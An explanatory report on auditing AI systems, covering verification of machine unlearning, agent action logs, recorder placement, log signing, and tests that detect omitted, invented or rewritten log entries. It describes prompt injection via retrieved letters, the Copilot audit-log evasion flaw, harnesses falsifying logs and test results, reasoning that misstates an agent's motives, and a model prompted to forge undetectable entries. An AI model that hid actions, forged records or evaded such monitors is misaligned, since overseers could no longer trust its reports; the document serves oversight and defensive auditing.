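Suppose patient 4071 asks the company to erase a blood result, as European law sometimes entitles people to do. The company has the result in a datastore and has never trained a model on it. It searches for the patient and deletes the result, its entry in the search index and a letter that quotes it.

To make this checkable, the company can publish the top hash of a Merkle tree covering the whole datastore. After the deletion, an auditor with access to the remaining records recomputes the top hash and compares it with the company's new one. If the hashes match, the auditor has the complete contents of that datastore and can search them for the patient. The machine that answers questions can attest that its software accepts only a datastore with the new hash. This stops the company from using the old version on that machine, but it could still have a copy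 elsewhere.

Suppose the company trained its model on the result. Deleting the file doesn't change the model. The company can train a new model without the record, which may cost as much as the original training, or it can try to adjust the existing weights. Either way, it then claims that the record's influence is gone. The auditor can confirm from a hash that the weights have changed, but not that the change removed anything about patient 4071.

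| What the auditor wants to confirm | Result in a datastore | Result in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The company removed it | Yes, by checking the remaining records against the top hash | Only by checking how the company trained the new model |
| It can't affect new answers | Yes, as far as the datastore is concerned | Not from the weights alone |
| No other copy exists | No | No |

### Why unlearning is hard to verify

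*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the goal of machine unlearning as removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model. It notes that definitions of an unlearning algorithm vary substantially.

Exact unlearning means retraining a model without the records being removed. A company can reduce the computation this takes by dividing its data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove patient 4071's result, it then has to retrain only the model that used it.

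Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. In one method, the company saves the change that each batch makes during training and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the record. This is much faster, but it doesn't undo the record's effect on later steps, which started from weights that the record had already shifted.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no one can prove from the finished weights that either kind of unlearning took place, because training can reach the same weights with or without the record. This is possible because each training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. For example, if a batch contains two patients' records whose gradients for a certain weight are 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.2. Two other patients' records with gradients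 of 0.25 and 0.15 have the same average, so they produce the same change to that weight.

A real model has far too many weights for a perfect match to be likely, but large batches tend to have similar averages. If σ² measures how much the gradients vary between records, the probability that the average of a batch of *b* records differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most

σ² / (*b* × ε²)

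Doubling the batch size halves this limit.

A dishonest company could use this to fake a retraining. It already has a log of the original training, with the batch used at each step and the weights that resulted. The company replaces each batch that contained patient 4071's result with one that doesn't contain it but would have had nearly the same effect. An auditor who repeats a step from the altered log gets almost the recorded weights, and has to accept small differences because computers round numbers differently. The log then seems to show that the company never used the record, even though the model hasn't changed.

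Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes reproduced the original steps with an error of about one millionth. They call these results preliminary and accept that a stricter check might catch the forgery. The effect of a very unusual record would probably also be harder to imitate, and such records are often the ones patients most want removed.

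If patient 4071 only cares about what the model reveals, it may not matter that the model came from their data when it could have come from other people's. But a regulator who asks whether the company carried out a deletion request wants to know what the company did, and identical weights can't show that. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure, either by re-running the training or by checking a proof of how the company carried it out.

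More recent tests show that unlearning is also hard to do well. Zhao and colleagues tried several methods on TOFU and found that the best, NPO, made the model worse at other tasks. The rest either failed to remove the material or severely damaged the model. Feldman and colleagues also report that NPO makes the model less useful.

The TOFU test wouldn't help an outside auditor much, because it compares the model with one trained without the deleted material. Researchers can train such a model for 200 invented authors, but the hospital couldn't do this for a large commercial model. If the company had already done it, it could use the new model instead of unlearning anything.

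The hospital could instead ask the company to remove a planted record of an invented patient. If the model still ranks the planted number first, the unlearning almost certainly failed. A low rank would again prove little, partly because the company may have removed the planted record but left the real ones.

### Copies of consulted text

A datastore keeps a record out of the weights only as long as nobody trains on the text the system retrieves. Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant for patient 4071's blood result on Monday, and the company deletes the result from the datastore on Tuesday. Monday's conversation still contains it. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations or caches its answers, it could repeat the result on Wednesday without consulting the datastore, and the retrieval log would have no entry for it. If the company later trains a model on old conversations, the result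 ends up in the weights.

The company can use the retrieval log to find which conversations received the result before the deletion. It can then delete those conversations, or at least remove the result from them, and keep them out of its training data. This works only if the log identifies each retrieved record and the company can trace what happened to every answer that used it.

### What a citation proves

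A log of retrieved documents shows what the system consulted, but not how much each document affected the answer. In SILO, the weights contribute to every prediction. If the weights give the word "high" a probability of 95% and the datastore gives it 90%, the model would very probably have written "high" without the datastore, but the system can still cite the passage it retrieved. In systems that add retrieved passages to the model's input, the model can answer from its weights instead.

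An auditor can test a citation by removing the document and asking the same question again, with the same settings and random choices. If the answer changes, the document probably made a difference. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on its weights, or the software may have retrieved another document with the same information. To tell which, the auditor can check what the software retrieved the second time and remove that too. For patient 4071, this might mean removing the blood result, then the letter that quotes it, then a note about the letter. If the model still gives the right creatinine value, and the value is too unusual to be a lucky guess, the company has probably trained the model on it.

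## Recording what an AI agent does

Suppose the company replaces its kidney program with an agent. The old program read a fixed set of results and answered yes or no, but the agent chooses what to look up. To learn why a patient's creatinine has risen, it might search the blood results, open old letters, ask a second agent to check the patient's medicines and message a doctor. Nobody can tell from the agent's code which records it read on a given day, so the hospital needs a log made while the agent was working.

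A long agent run is hard to reconstruct without a record of the agent's actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Brian Kuan, who writes logging software for agents, says the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days. He says Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct them by hand and could retrieve only some of the logs.

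### What one entry needs

The table shows an invented entry for one reading of patient 4071's blood results. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer from the log without it.

| Field | Sample entry | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 881, entry 7, follows entry 6 | Was this a first attempt, or a retry after a refusal? |
| Agent and user | kidney-agent-2, for Dr Shah | Who asked for the work? |
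| Versions | Model 4.1, database tool 2.3 | Did a faulty version cause the mistake? |
| Tool call | Blood database: patient 4071, creatinine, 3 March 2025 to 3 March 2026 | Did the agent ask for more than it needed? |
| Authorisation | Rule 12, version 3: allowed | Did the rules in force that day permit it? |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:14:07 | Had the laboratory posted the latest result yet? |
| Data returned | Six results, hash 7be2… | Which values did the agent work from? |
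| Outcome | Completed | Did any data leave the database? |

Many existing tools leave out the details of each call an agent makes. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that lists every call to a database but not the queries or results. An auditor can't reconstruct any of the agent's actions from such a log, even though it covers all of them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* uses eight groups of fields and separates what the model proposed from what the tool ran. This matters if the agent asks for one patient's results and a faulty tool fetches the whole ward's. An entry with only the proposal would look harmless. The other groups cover:

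- the automatic checks on the action
- any human approval
- the effects
- the documents the agent had consulted, with their hashes
- the versions of the code
- for delegated work, which agent asked for it and under what authority

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a retrieved document contained malicious instructions for the agent. Searching a plain text log for the safety check on the resulting action returned 79 matches, and searching it for the delegation involved returned 13. Only one match was correct in each case. Searching the named fields returned only the correct entry both times. The comparison favors the new system because its developers planted the failures and wrote the searches, and because a mature commercial logging product would probably do better than plain text.

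The extra fields take little storage or time. An entry takes up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for the plain log, so a million entries need about half a gigabyte. Writing an entry takes a little over twice as long as in the plain log, but still only a small fraction of a millisecond. The developers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, and found a similar pattern.

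The log should also include changes to the agent's own notes. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on that told the agent to edit a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. If the log covered only calls to outside tools, an auditor might never learn why the agent's behaviour later changed.

### Keeping the data or only its hash

A log with full arguments and results is a second collection of patient records that someone has to protect. One response is to log only hashes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that forbids raw inputs and outputs and replaces the arguments of a tool call with a hash. A company that needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system, linked to the log by entry number.

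This can remove the information an auditor is looking for. The March 2026 version of Sharif's proposal includes a sample log of an agent that pays someone £500. Its six entries cover the start of the session, a sanctions check, the answer, the decision to pay, the payment and the end of the session. None of them identifies who received the money. An auditor who had the original payment instruction could hash it and confirm that it matched, but couldn't get the recipient's name from the log.

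Hashing also fails to hide content that is easy to guess. A request for one patient's creatinine results, for example, may differ from other requests only in the patient number. Anyone who knows the format can then hash the request for every possible patient in a few seconds and see which one matches. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original content from its hash, which is true of a long letter but not of a request this predictable.

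Kuan's package, halo-record, stores a hash and a redacted summary that an auditor can read. The package redacts text that matches common formats of passwords and personal data, according to Help Net Security, so it would probably miss a diagnosis written in ordinary prose.

*Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the full contents of each entry, encrypted, outside the log. The log contains only their hash and some basic facts, such as the time and the name of the tool. Software derives a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, then a key for each entry from the batch key:

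*K*ₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, entry *i*)

HKDF is a standard function for making new keys from old ones, and nobody can run it backwards. If three entries out of a thousand look suspicious, the company can give the auditor the keys to those three, and these keys won't open any other entries. Someone who obtains a batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch.

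This suits the hospital better than hashes alone, because the exact request survives. But the company has to keep the encrypted contents. If it loses them and nobody else has a copy, the hash proves that an entry existed but not what was in it.

### Judging a whole log

To reach a verdict that would stand up to challenge, Nian and colleagues argue, an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. They turn these into five dimensions of auditability, all of which they treat as necessary, with measures for each:

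- Action recoverability is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the average share of the necessary fields in each entry. If the agent made 200 readings and the log has 190 of them, each with four of the eight necessary fields, it scores 95% and 50%.
- Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases in the log, such as refusals, approvals and retries, along with how much is missing. Suppose the agent emails a patient's results to a GP after the system has blocked an earlier version. From the final email alone, an auditor can't tell whether a doctor approved the new version or the agent found a way round the block.
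- Policy checkability is the share of rules for which the log allows a verdict, and how long it takes to discover a violation.
- Responsibility attribution is the share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back, from the tool through each agent to the person who asked.
- Evidence integrity is the strength of the protection against later changes, and the time it takes to check.

The hospital can't calculate some of these scores from the log alone. It can't tell that 190 readings are 95% of the total unless it knows there were 200. A developer can count them in a test, but the hospital would need another source for the total. The same problem affects phases, because an approval missing from the log may have happened without being recorded, or may never have happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They give no guidance on what scores are good enough.

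The dimensions are still useful before the hospital signs a contract, when it can insist on particular fields. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for this purpose, on which a developer answers one question about each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The card covers only rules that software can check, such as "no email without approval". It doesn't help with a rule against revealing anything that could identify a patient, because someone has to judge which details could do so.

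### Where to put the recorder

The fields an entry can have depend on where the recorder sits.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompts, proposed calls, retries, approvals, results | What a tool does once it has the call | The operator, or anyone who takes over the harness |
| In a gateway between agent and tools | Every call and answer that passes through | Steps inside the harness, and calls by another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
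| In the operating system | Files opened, programs started, network connections | The reason for an action, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The machine's administrator |
| In attested hardware | Whatever the approved recorder can observe | Anything that doesn't reach that recorder | Whoever supplies the approved software, or breaks the hardware |

halo-record is a small example of a recorder inside the agent's own software. It has about 5,300 lines of code, and a developer can add it to an agent with one line. It writes each tool call, model call, reading of data and approval to a hash-chained file that anyone can check for free. Customers still need an outside witness, and Kuan plans to fund the project by selling that service, according to Help Net Security. He says that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

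A gateway can also refuse a call. Nian and colleagues tested their own system, Aegis, which checks each tool call against a set of rules and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. This is good evidence that recording every call is practical. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but this test is weak evidence of how well it would block new attacks.

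Aegis relies on code in the agent's program to send each call for checking, so the company could presumably leave that code out. A gateway is much harder to avoid if the hospital runs it and keeps the database password there, because the agent then has no other way to reach the blood results.

An operating system recorder is useful when the agent writes its own programs. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads a folder of 300 blood results. The harness's log may show only that the agent ran a script, and a gateway may show nothing. The operating system can record that the script read each of the 300 files. If the script queries a database on another machine instead, the operating system records the connection to that machine but not which patients' records the script requested. Nitro, the fast logging system that tags events as they happen, works at the operating system level.

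Attested hardware lets outsiders confirm which recorder was running, but it doesn't help the recorder capture more activity. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests putting the gateway in a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that the hospital could check that nobody had modified it, but leaves this for future work. The database would still have to refuse requests from anywhere else, or the company could run a second agent that bypassed the gateway.

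### Records from everyone involved

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that authorised parties be able to reconstruct what a system did. They can do so only if someone has decided in advance who keeps which records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides the record-keeping between the user, the agent and the services it calls. In its example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents took part, belonging to the traveller, a booking agency and an airline, and the traveller has to show which of them went wrong to get a refund.

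The hospital would store Dr Shah's request, the company would store the agent's decisions and delegations, and the database would store each reading. Every record would include the run number, 881, and a reference to the event that led to it, so an auditor could link them. Separate records would show changes to the agent's permissions, because a doctor might approve wider access halfway through a run. The database would record the request it received, not the agent's description of it.

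The shared number weakens privacy because anyone with several of these logs could use it to follow a user's activity from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the number for the auditor or using a different one with each service. They also say their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of every part collude. The design therefore gives patient 4071 little protection against a hospital and a company that agree on a false story.

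### Writing the entry before the action

The hospital's interface wrote its log before releasing any data, so that a crash couldn't leave a reading unrecorded. With agents, there is another reason to write the log first. Suppose the agent may email results outside the hospital only if a doctor approves. If the company writes the entry after the email has gone, it could have looked for the approval afterwards and filled in the field to match. An entry that existed before the email is evidence that the approval was checked before sending.

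Sharif's March version had no rule about this, and its sample log shows why one was needed. The entry for the £500 payment is timestamped 14:00:00.320 but includes the outcome and a duration of 890 milliseconds, so the software must have finished writing it after the payment.

The August version adds a field for whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The software must log refusals and referrals to a person before anything else happens. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work, and another entry with the result. An auditor has to read the two together, because "success" in the earlier entry means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. If the action was sending an email, for example, and the later entry is missing, the auditor has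 to check with the mail server to find out whether the email was sent.

The new field doesn't prove much by itself, since the company can write "before" at any time. The gateway could provide stronger evidence by sending the entry's hash to a witness and holding the email until the witness had signed it. The recipient's mail server would separately record when the email arrived. Waiting for a witness would slow the agent down, so it makes more sense for emails and deletions than for each of 200 readings.

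### Who signs the entries

An agent that can run commands may be able to read a signing key stored on the same machine. A letter with hidden instructions could then get the agent to sign a false entry with a valid signature. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to the key.

Sharif's proposal is inconsistent about who signs the entries. For deployments that need more assurance, the August version recommends that a separate component write the entries and sign them with its own key. But the signing instructions still use the agent's private key, probably left over from the March version. Kühlewind and Birkholz are clearer. They accept an agent's own records for monitoring, but not for settling a dispute with an outsider. In AGTP-LOG, an IETF (2026) draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them.

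The safest arrangement is to keep the recorder on a separate machine that accepts new entries from the agent but no changes to old ones. This protects the hospital from the company only if someone other than the company runs that machine.

### How current agent software compares

Nian and colleagues ran an automated security scan on six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to find out how ready existing agents are for auditing. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

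The inference is plausible but indirect, because the scan looked for security flaws, not missing log fields. The researchers call the total a lower bound, which seems doubtful. When they scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its add-ons wide permissions. In the six-project scan, the tool put only 134 findings in its highest confidence group, which may be a safer number.

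Their review of earlier work is more direct evidence. None of the approaches they compared covered all five dimensions, and only two offered any protection against changes to the record.

Nian and colleagues point out that they used their own tools in all their experiments and examined no commercial systems. They also did not carry out a complete audit of any working agent. They have shown that the parts are feasible, but not that an auditor could use them together to settle a real dispute.

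### Proposed standards

If every company used its own log format, an auditor would need new software for each one. Several groups have proposed common formats, but none is an established standard yet.

Some of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates it. Sharif's draft and the one by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual submissions, so neither has the IETF's endorsement. The August version of Sharif's draft expires in February 2027. Kühlewind and Birkholz published theirs in September 2026, and its field names are still placeholders. They suggest combining it with Verifiable Agent Conversations, another IETF draft, which defines a common format that software could translate different companies' agent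 logs into.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, uses attested hardware. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing products, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A TRACE record is a signed document that links the hardware environment, the software, the rules in force, the type of data and the tools the agent used. The hospital could use such a record to check that the approved version of the agent had run under rule 12 and used the blood database.

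OPAQUE's chief executive says TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". That claim seems too strong, because attested software can still leave out a reading. TRACE also uses AMD's memory encryption, so the recent attacks on AMD's TEEs could undermine it.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance for the TRACE specification. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the software's download page, calls it a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Developers downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many use it for real work. Infosecurity Magazine first reported that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but corrected the article after learning that the official statements no longer mentioned the coalition.

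### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only an agent's final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. Nian and colleagues tested a way to find out which of several agents wrote each part. A language model chooses each word from several likely ones, and their method uses a secret key to shift these choices slightly. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can use these patterns to work out where one agent stopped and another started.

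In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with everything that identified the agents removed, its score for naming the right agent was 21.5% to 24.5%. This was better than other methods, which scored between 0% and 4.2%, but still far too low to assign blame.

The company would also have to add the patterns while the agents were writing, so the method wouldn't work on text written without them. The patterns also identify only which agent wrote the text. If the second agent wrote "creatinine is stable", the pattern wouldn't reveal whether it had read patient 4071's results or someone else's. Nian and colleagues say that no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace. Signing an old log doesn't help either, because the signature protects the log only against changes made after it was signed.

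### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor who wants to know why the agent opened patient 4071's old letters may find an explanation there. If the reasoning mentions an instruction in one of the letters, for example, the auditor can open that letter and look for it.

But the agent's explanation of an action may be wrong. The model produces its reasoning as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what led to the action. The agent might write that it is checking for earlier kidney disease when it is really following a hidden instruction in a document it doesn't mention.

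*Agent Flight Recorder* records only the action the model proposed, not its reasoning. Its developers argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, can expose private information or trade secrets, and may be covered by a supplier's ban on logging. Sharif allows a hash of the reasoning, which makes later changes to the text detectable but doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

The company should probably keep the agent's reasoning, encrypted and in its own field, when the supplier allows it. Running the agent again might produce different reasoning, so the company may have no other chance to save it. The company should record the purpose of a reading from Dr Shah's request, not from this reasoning, because the agent didn't write the request. If Dr Shah asked about the patient's kidneys and the database shows that the agent opened psychiatric letters, the company should have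 to explain why, even if the agent wrote at the time that it was doing a kidney check.

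## Whether a log is complete and true

An unbroken hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent reads three patients' blood results on a doctor's instructions, then reads a fourth patient's results for a research project, and the company's software logs only the first three readings, the chain will still be unbroken.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao turns this problem into a proof. Suppose the hospital wants to check the claim that a doctor approved every reading in March, and it has only the company's log, which lists three approved readings. At least two histories fit that log:

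- The agent made three readings, all with approval, and logged them.
- The agent made the same three readings and a fourth without approval, which it didn't log.

The claim is true in one history and false in the other, but the log is identical, so an auditor who sees only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the fourth reading took place and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

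The same reasoning applies to any log the company hands over, because there is always a possible history with one more violation that nobody logged. Records that only the company writes can therefore never establish that no violation occurred. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't change this, because omitting a reading doesn't affect them. Approvals have the same weakness. If only the agent's own software records Dr Shah clicking "approve", the hospital can't establish that she did.

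The claim is much easier to refute. If the hospital's database shows that the agent read patient 2210's results, and the hospital's complete log of approvals contains no approval for that reading, then the claim is false even if many other records are missing.

The proof assumes that:

- The company and its agent may leave out actions but never record an action they didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as the hospital's database, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the company can't alter or forge its records.
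- An approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.
- A record that counts as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.
- The auditor's method must never give a wrong verdict.

It is generous to assume that the company never invents entries. Dropping that assumption would not let an auditor prove anything more from the log alone, because a company that can invent entries has even more ways to produce the same log. The assumption matters more when an auditor relies on the company's own entry to show that a violation took place, but companies rarely have a reason to invent their own violations.

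The ban on wrong verdicts is stricter than ordinary auditing, where some risk of error is acceptable. Zhao leaves out sampling and how large an error must be to matter. A hospital might reasonably believe a company that allows surprise inspections and has staff who would report misconduct, but the hospital's confidence would then come from the inspections and staff, and the log would add little.

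### What agent software leaves out

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them the harness was the only writer of the log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept append-only logs, and one of those included a checksum that the software itself computed.

An AI model did the searching and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. The human reviewers checked other parts of the survey but not this one. The survey covered only software with public source code, which excludes products such as Claude Code.

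The researchers tested false entries with aider, a coding assistant. In 14 runs, they made aider leave the model's reply out of its log. In another 14, they made it add a sentence in which the agent appeared to report that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Harnesses also lose log entries without any tampering. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the calls nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains a setting it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, and 19 runs had at least one missing call.

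SWE-agent never ran the calls it blocked, so these gaps hide attempts to use data but no actual use. If the kidney agent tried to read a patient's HIV test and the harness blocked the call, the hospital would want to know about the attempt.

How often this happened depended on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs would have misled a reader when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, 12 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 on GPT-5.5. A company could therefore make its log more misleading by switching models, without changing the logging software.

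### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files. In 2025, a user could word a request so that Copilot summarised a file without properly recording the access in the audit log. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed this flaw in early July, according to Heise's *AI assistant*. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, lists malicious insiders among those who could have used it.

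Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August and rated it "important", but decided not to notify customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. In Korman's account, which the company Pistachio published, Microsoft told him in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. He objected because it was so easy to trigger that people would do so by accident. Any organisation that had used Copilot before the fix might have an incomplete log and no reason to suspect it.

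Korman's objection seems right. A customer who knew about the gap could at least stop treating the old log as proof that nobody had opened a file.

Later that summer, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, wasn't logging certain administrative actions. Some of these concerned who could use an agent and whether its activity was logged. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October 2025, but Datadog later found that two of the four event types it had reported were again being logged inconsistently.

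Hospital staff can look for such faults themselves by asking the agent to read the records of invented patients, then checking that each reading appears in the log. They would need to repeat the test after every update, since a fault can return. The test works well for honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could log the hospital's test readings correctly and leave out its own readings.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

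Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false log by reading it closely. They used five coding agents on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real systems, and six came from a standard set of software bugs. Each agent did each task twice, which produced 140 logs. Three AI models read the logs, the results of a failing test from before the run, and the final code changes. They had to identify what the agent did and what fault it was dealing with.

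In another test, the researchers made one change to each of 115 logs by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding a false one. The readers saw altered and unaltered logs separately and had to say which had been changed. Volunteers did some of the same tasks.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered logs | Flagged unaltered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
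| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The logs helped the models find faults, which they named in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The logs were much less useful for showing whether they were themselves true. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs as altered. Claude did best overall because it raised few false alarms.

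Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem if false logs are rare. If 10 logs in 1,000 were false, then at the rates in the table, Claude would flag about 5 of them, along with about 52 genuine ones. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of the false logs and more than 400 genuine ones.

These rates apply to fairly careful forgeries. The researchers revised the software that made the changes five times, until Claude could barely tell an altered log from the original when shown both side by side. Readers would probably catch clumsier changes more often.

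The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label whether each passage was more than the agent's own account. Claude labeled 87% of its quotes as more than that, but only 69% were. The corresponding figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the lower figures are generous, because they include tool results that the harness had written into the log. Only 16% to 22% of the quotes came from material the harness hadn't written.

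Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The researchers gave two of the models the falsified aider logs and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude answered that 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply were unfaithful, but so were 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek doubted more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones.

The models did better with the invented sentence about passing tests, perhaps because the log contained no test output to support it. Claude caught it in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what the agent had done, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. An auditor who uses a model to summarise logs may therefore get a confident summary of a false log, even from a model that could have spotted the problem if asked.

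### Comparing the log with a second one

Dai and colleagues propose comparing the harness's log with a ledger kept outside the harness. The harness has to call the model, and it has to act on the computer where the work takes place, so they put a recorder at each of these points. The method works like this:

1. A program between the harness and the model records every request and every reply.
2. A second recorder notes every program that starts, every file that changes and, in later versions, every program's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded.
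3. Both recorders write to the ledger, which the harness can't change. Each row contains a hash of the row before it, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another program copies the harness's log as it grows, so that later edits show.
4. After the run, software splits the harness's log into pieces, each containing one message from the agent, one tool call or one tool result.
5. The software looks for pieces that are in the ledger but missing from the log. These are omissions.
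6. It then looks for pieces that are in the log but missing from the ledger. These are inventions or rewritten entries.

For the hospital's agent, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Ledger | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Request for patient 4071's creatinine | Request for patient 4071's creatinine | Match |
| Request for patient 2210's HIV test | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | "I checked the dose with the pharmacy agent" | Invention |
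| Creatinine result: 212 | Creatinine result: 112 | Rewritten entry |

The software has to ignore some text that a harness legitimately adds to its log without sending it to the model. The researchers wrote a short list of exemptions based on where the text appears, never on its wording. If exemptions depended on wording, a harness that falsifies its log could hide invented text by using exempt wording.

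Software makes the comparison because the ledger didn't help readers much. When the three models received it with the log in the 140 original runs, the share of faults they named changed by at most about two percentage points.

### How many alterations the comparison found

The fairest test used three of the agents, running on GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered logs. It found omissions in 15 of them, all SWE-agent logs that really had lost tool calls.

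A check that raises no false alarms might be too lenient. To test for this, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the software flagged all 199.

In a test on logs from DeepSeek runs, which covered all five agents, the software detected 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less certain. It flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs using only the exemptions chosen in advance, and one after the researchers read some of the logs and added exemptions. Most of the 37 involved a final tool result that the harness had logged but never sent to the model because the run had ended.

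One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed a final test result from "failed" to "passed". The comparison skipped that result under this exemption because it had never gone back to the model. A separate check of the program's exit code could have exposed the change.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write a false entry that the comparison would miss. It made 100 attempts. The comparison caught all 65 that used new text and missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. In the hospital's case, the company could copy the agent's genuine statement that it had checked one patient's medicines and insert it after a reading where the agent made no such check. The text would match the ledger, even though the agent made the statement only once.

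Halfway through, the researchers repaired a stricter version of the comparison, in which each ledger entry can usually match only one log entry. After the repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. But the stricter version also flagged 2 of one agent's 21 unaltered logs that the original comparison had passed.

A harness can also give the model false results, and the record of their messages then contains the same false results as the log. In 11 runs, the researchers made one harness replace failing test results with passing ones before the model saw them. Exit codes exposed the change in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. The recorder between the harness and the model would have missed these changes, so the method needs both the recorder and the exit codes.

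These results come from a preprint by the people who designed the comparison and made most of the alterations. All the tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Coding also suits the method unusually well, because a test program's exit code shows whether the test passed. An exit code from a database program would show that a query succeeded, but not whose blood results it returned. A hospital would need the database to keep its own record of each query. Comparing two records should still work there, but it can't be expected to match the 64 of 66 alterations found here.

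### Ways around a second writer

A second writer records only what reaches it. Dai and colleagues did the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in an isolated network whose only exit was the recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded. Isolation like this is much easier on a test machine than in a company with hundreds of servers. Zhao considers an independent record necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor also needs evidence that no action could bypass it. The hospital can provide that evidence for its own database, but not for a copy of the blood results that the company already has, because reading the copy never involves the database.

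A second record may also fail to show who acted. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway's log shows one more email than the agent's log. The auditor can't tell from the gateway's log whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the extra email. The remedy is to give the agent an account that nobody else can use.

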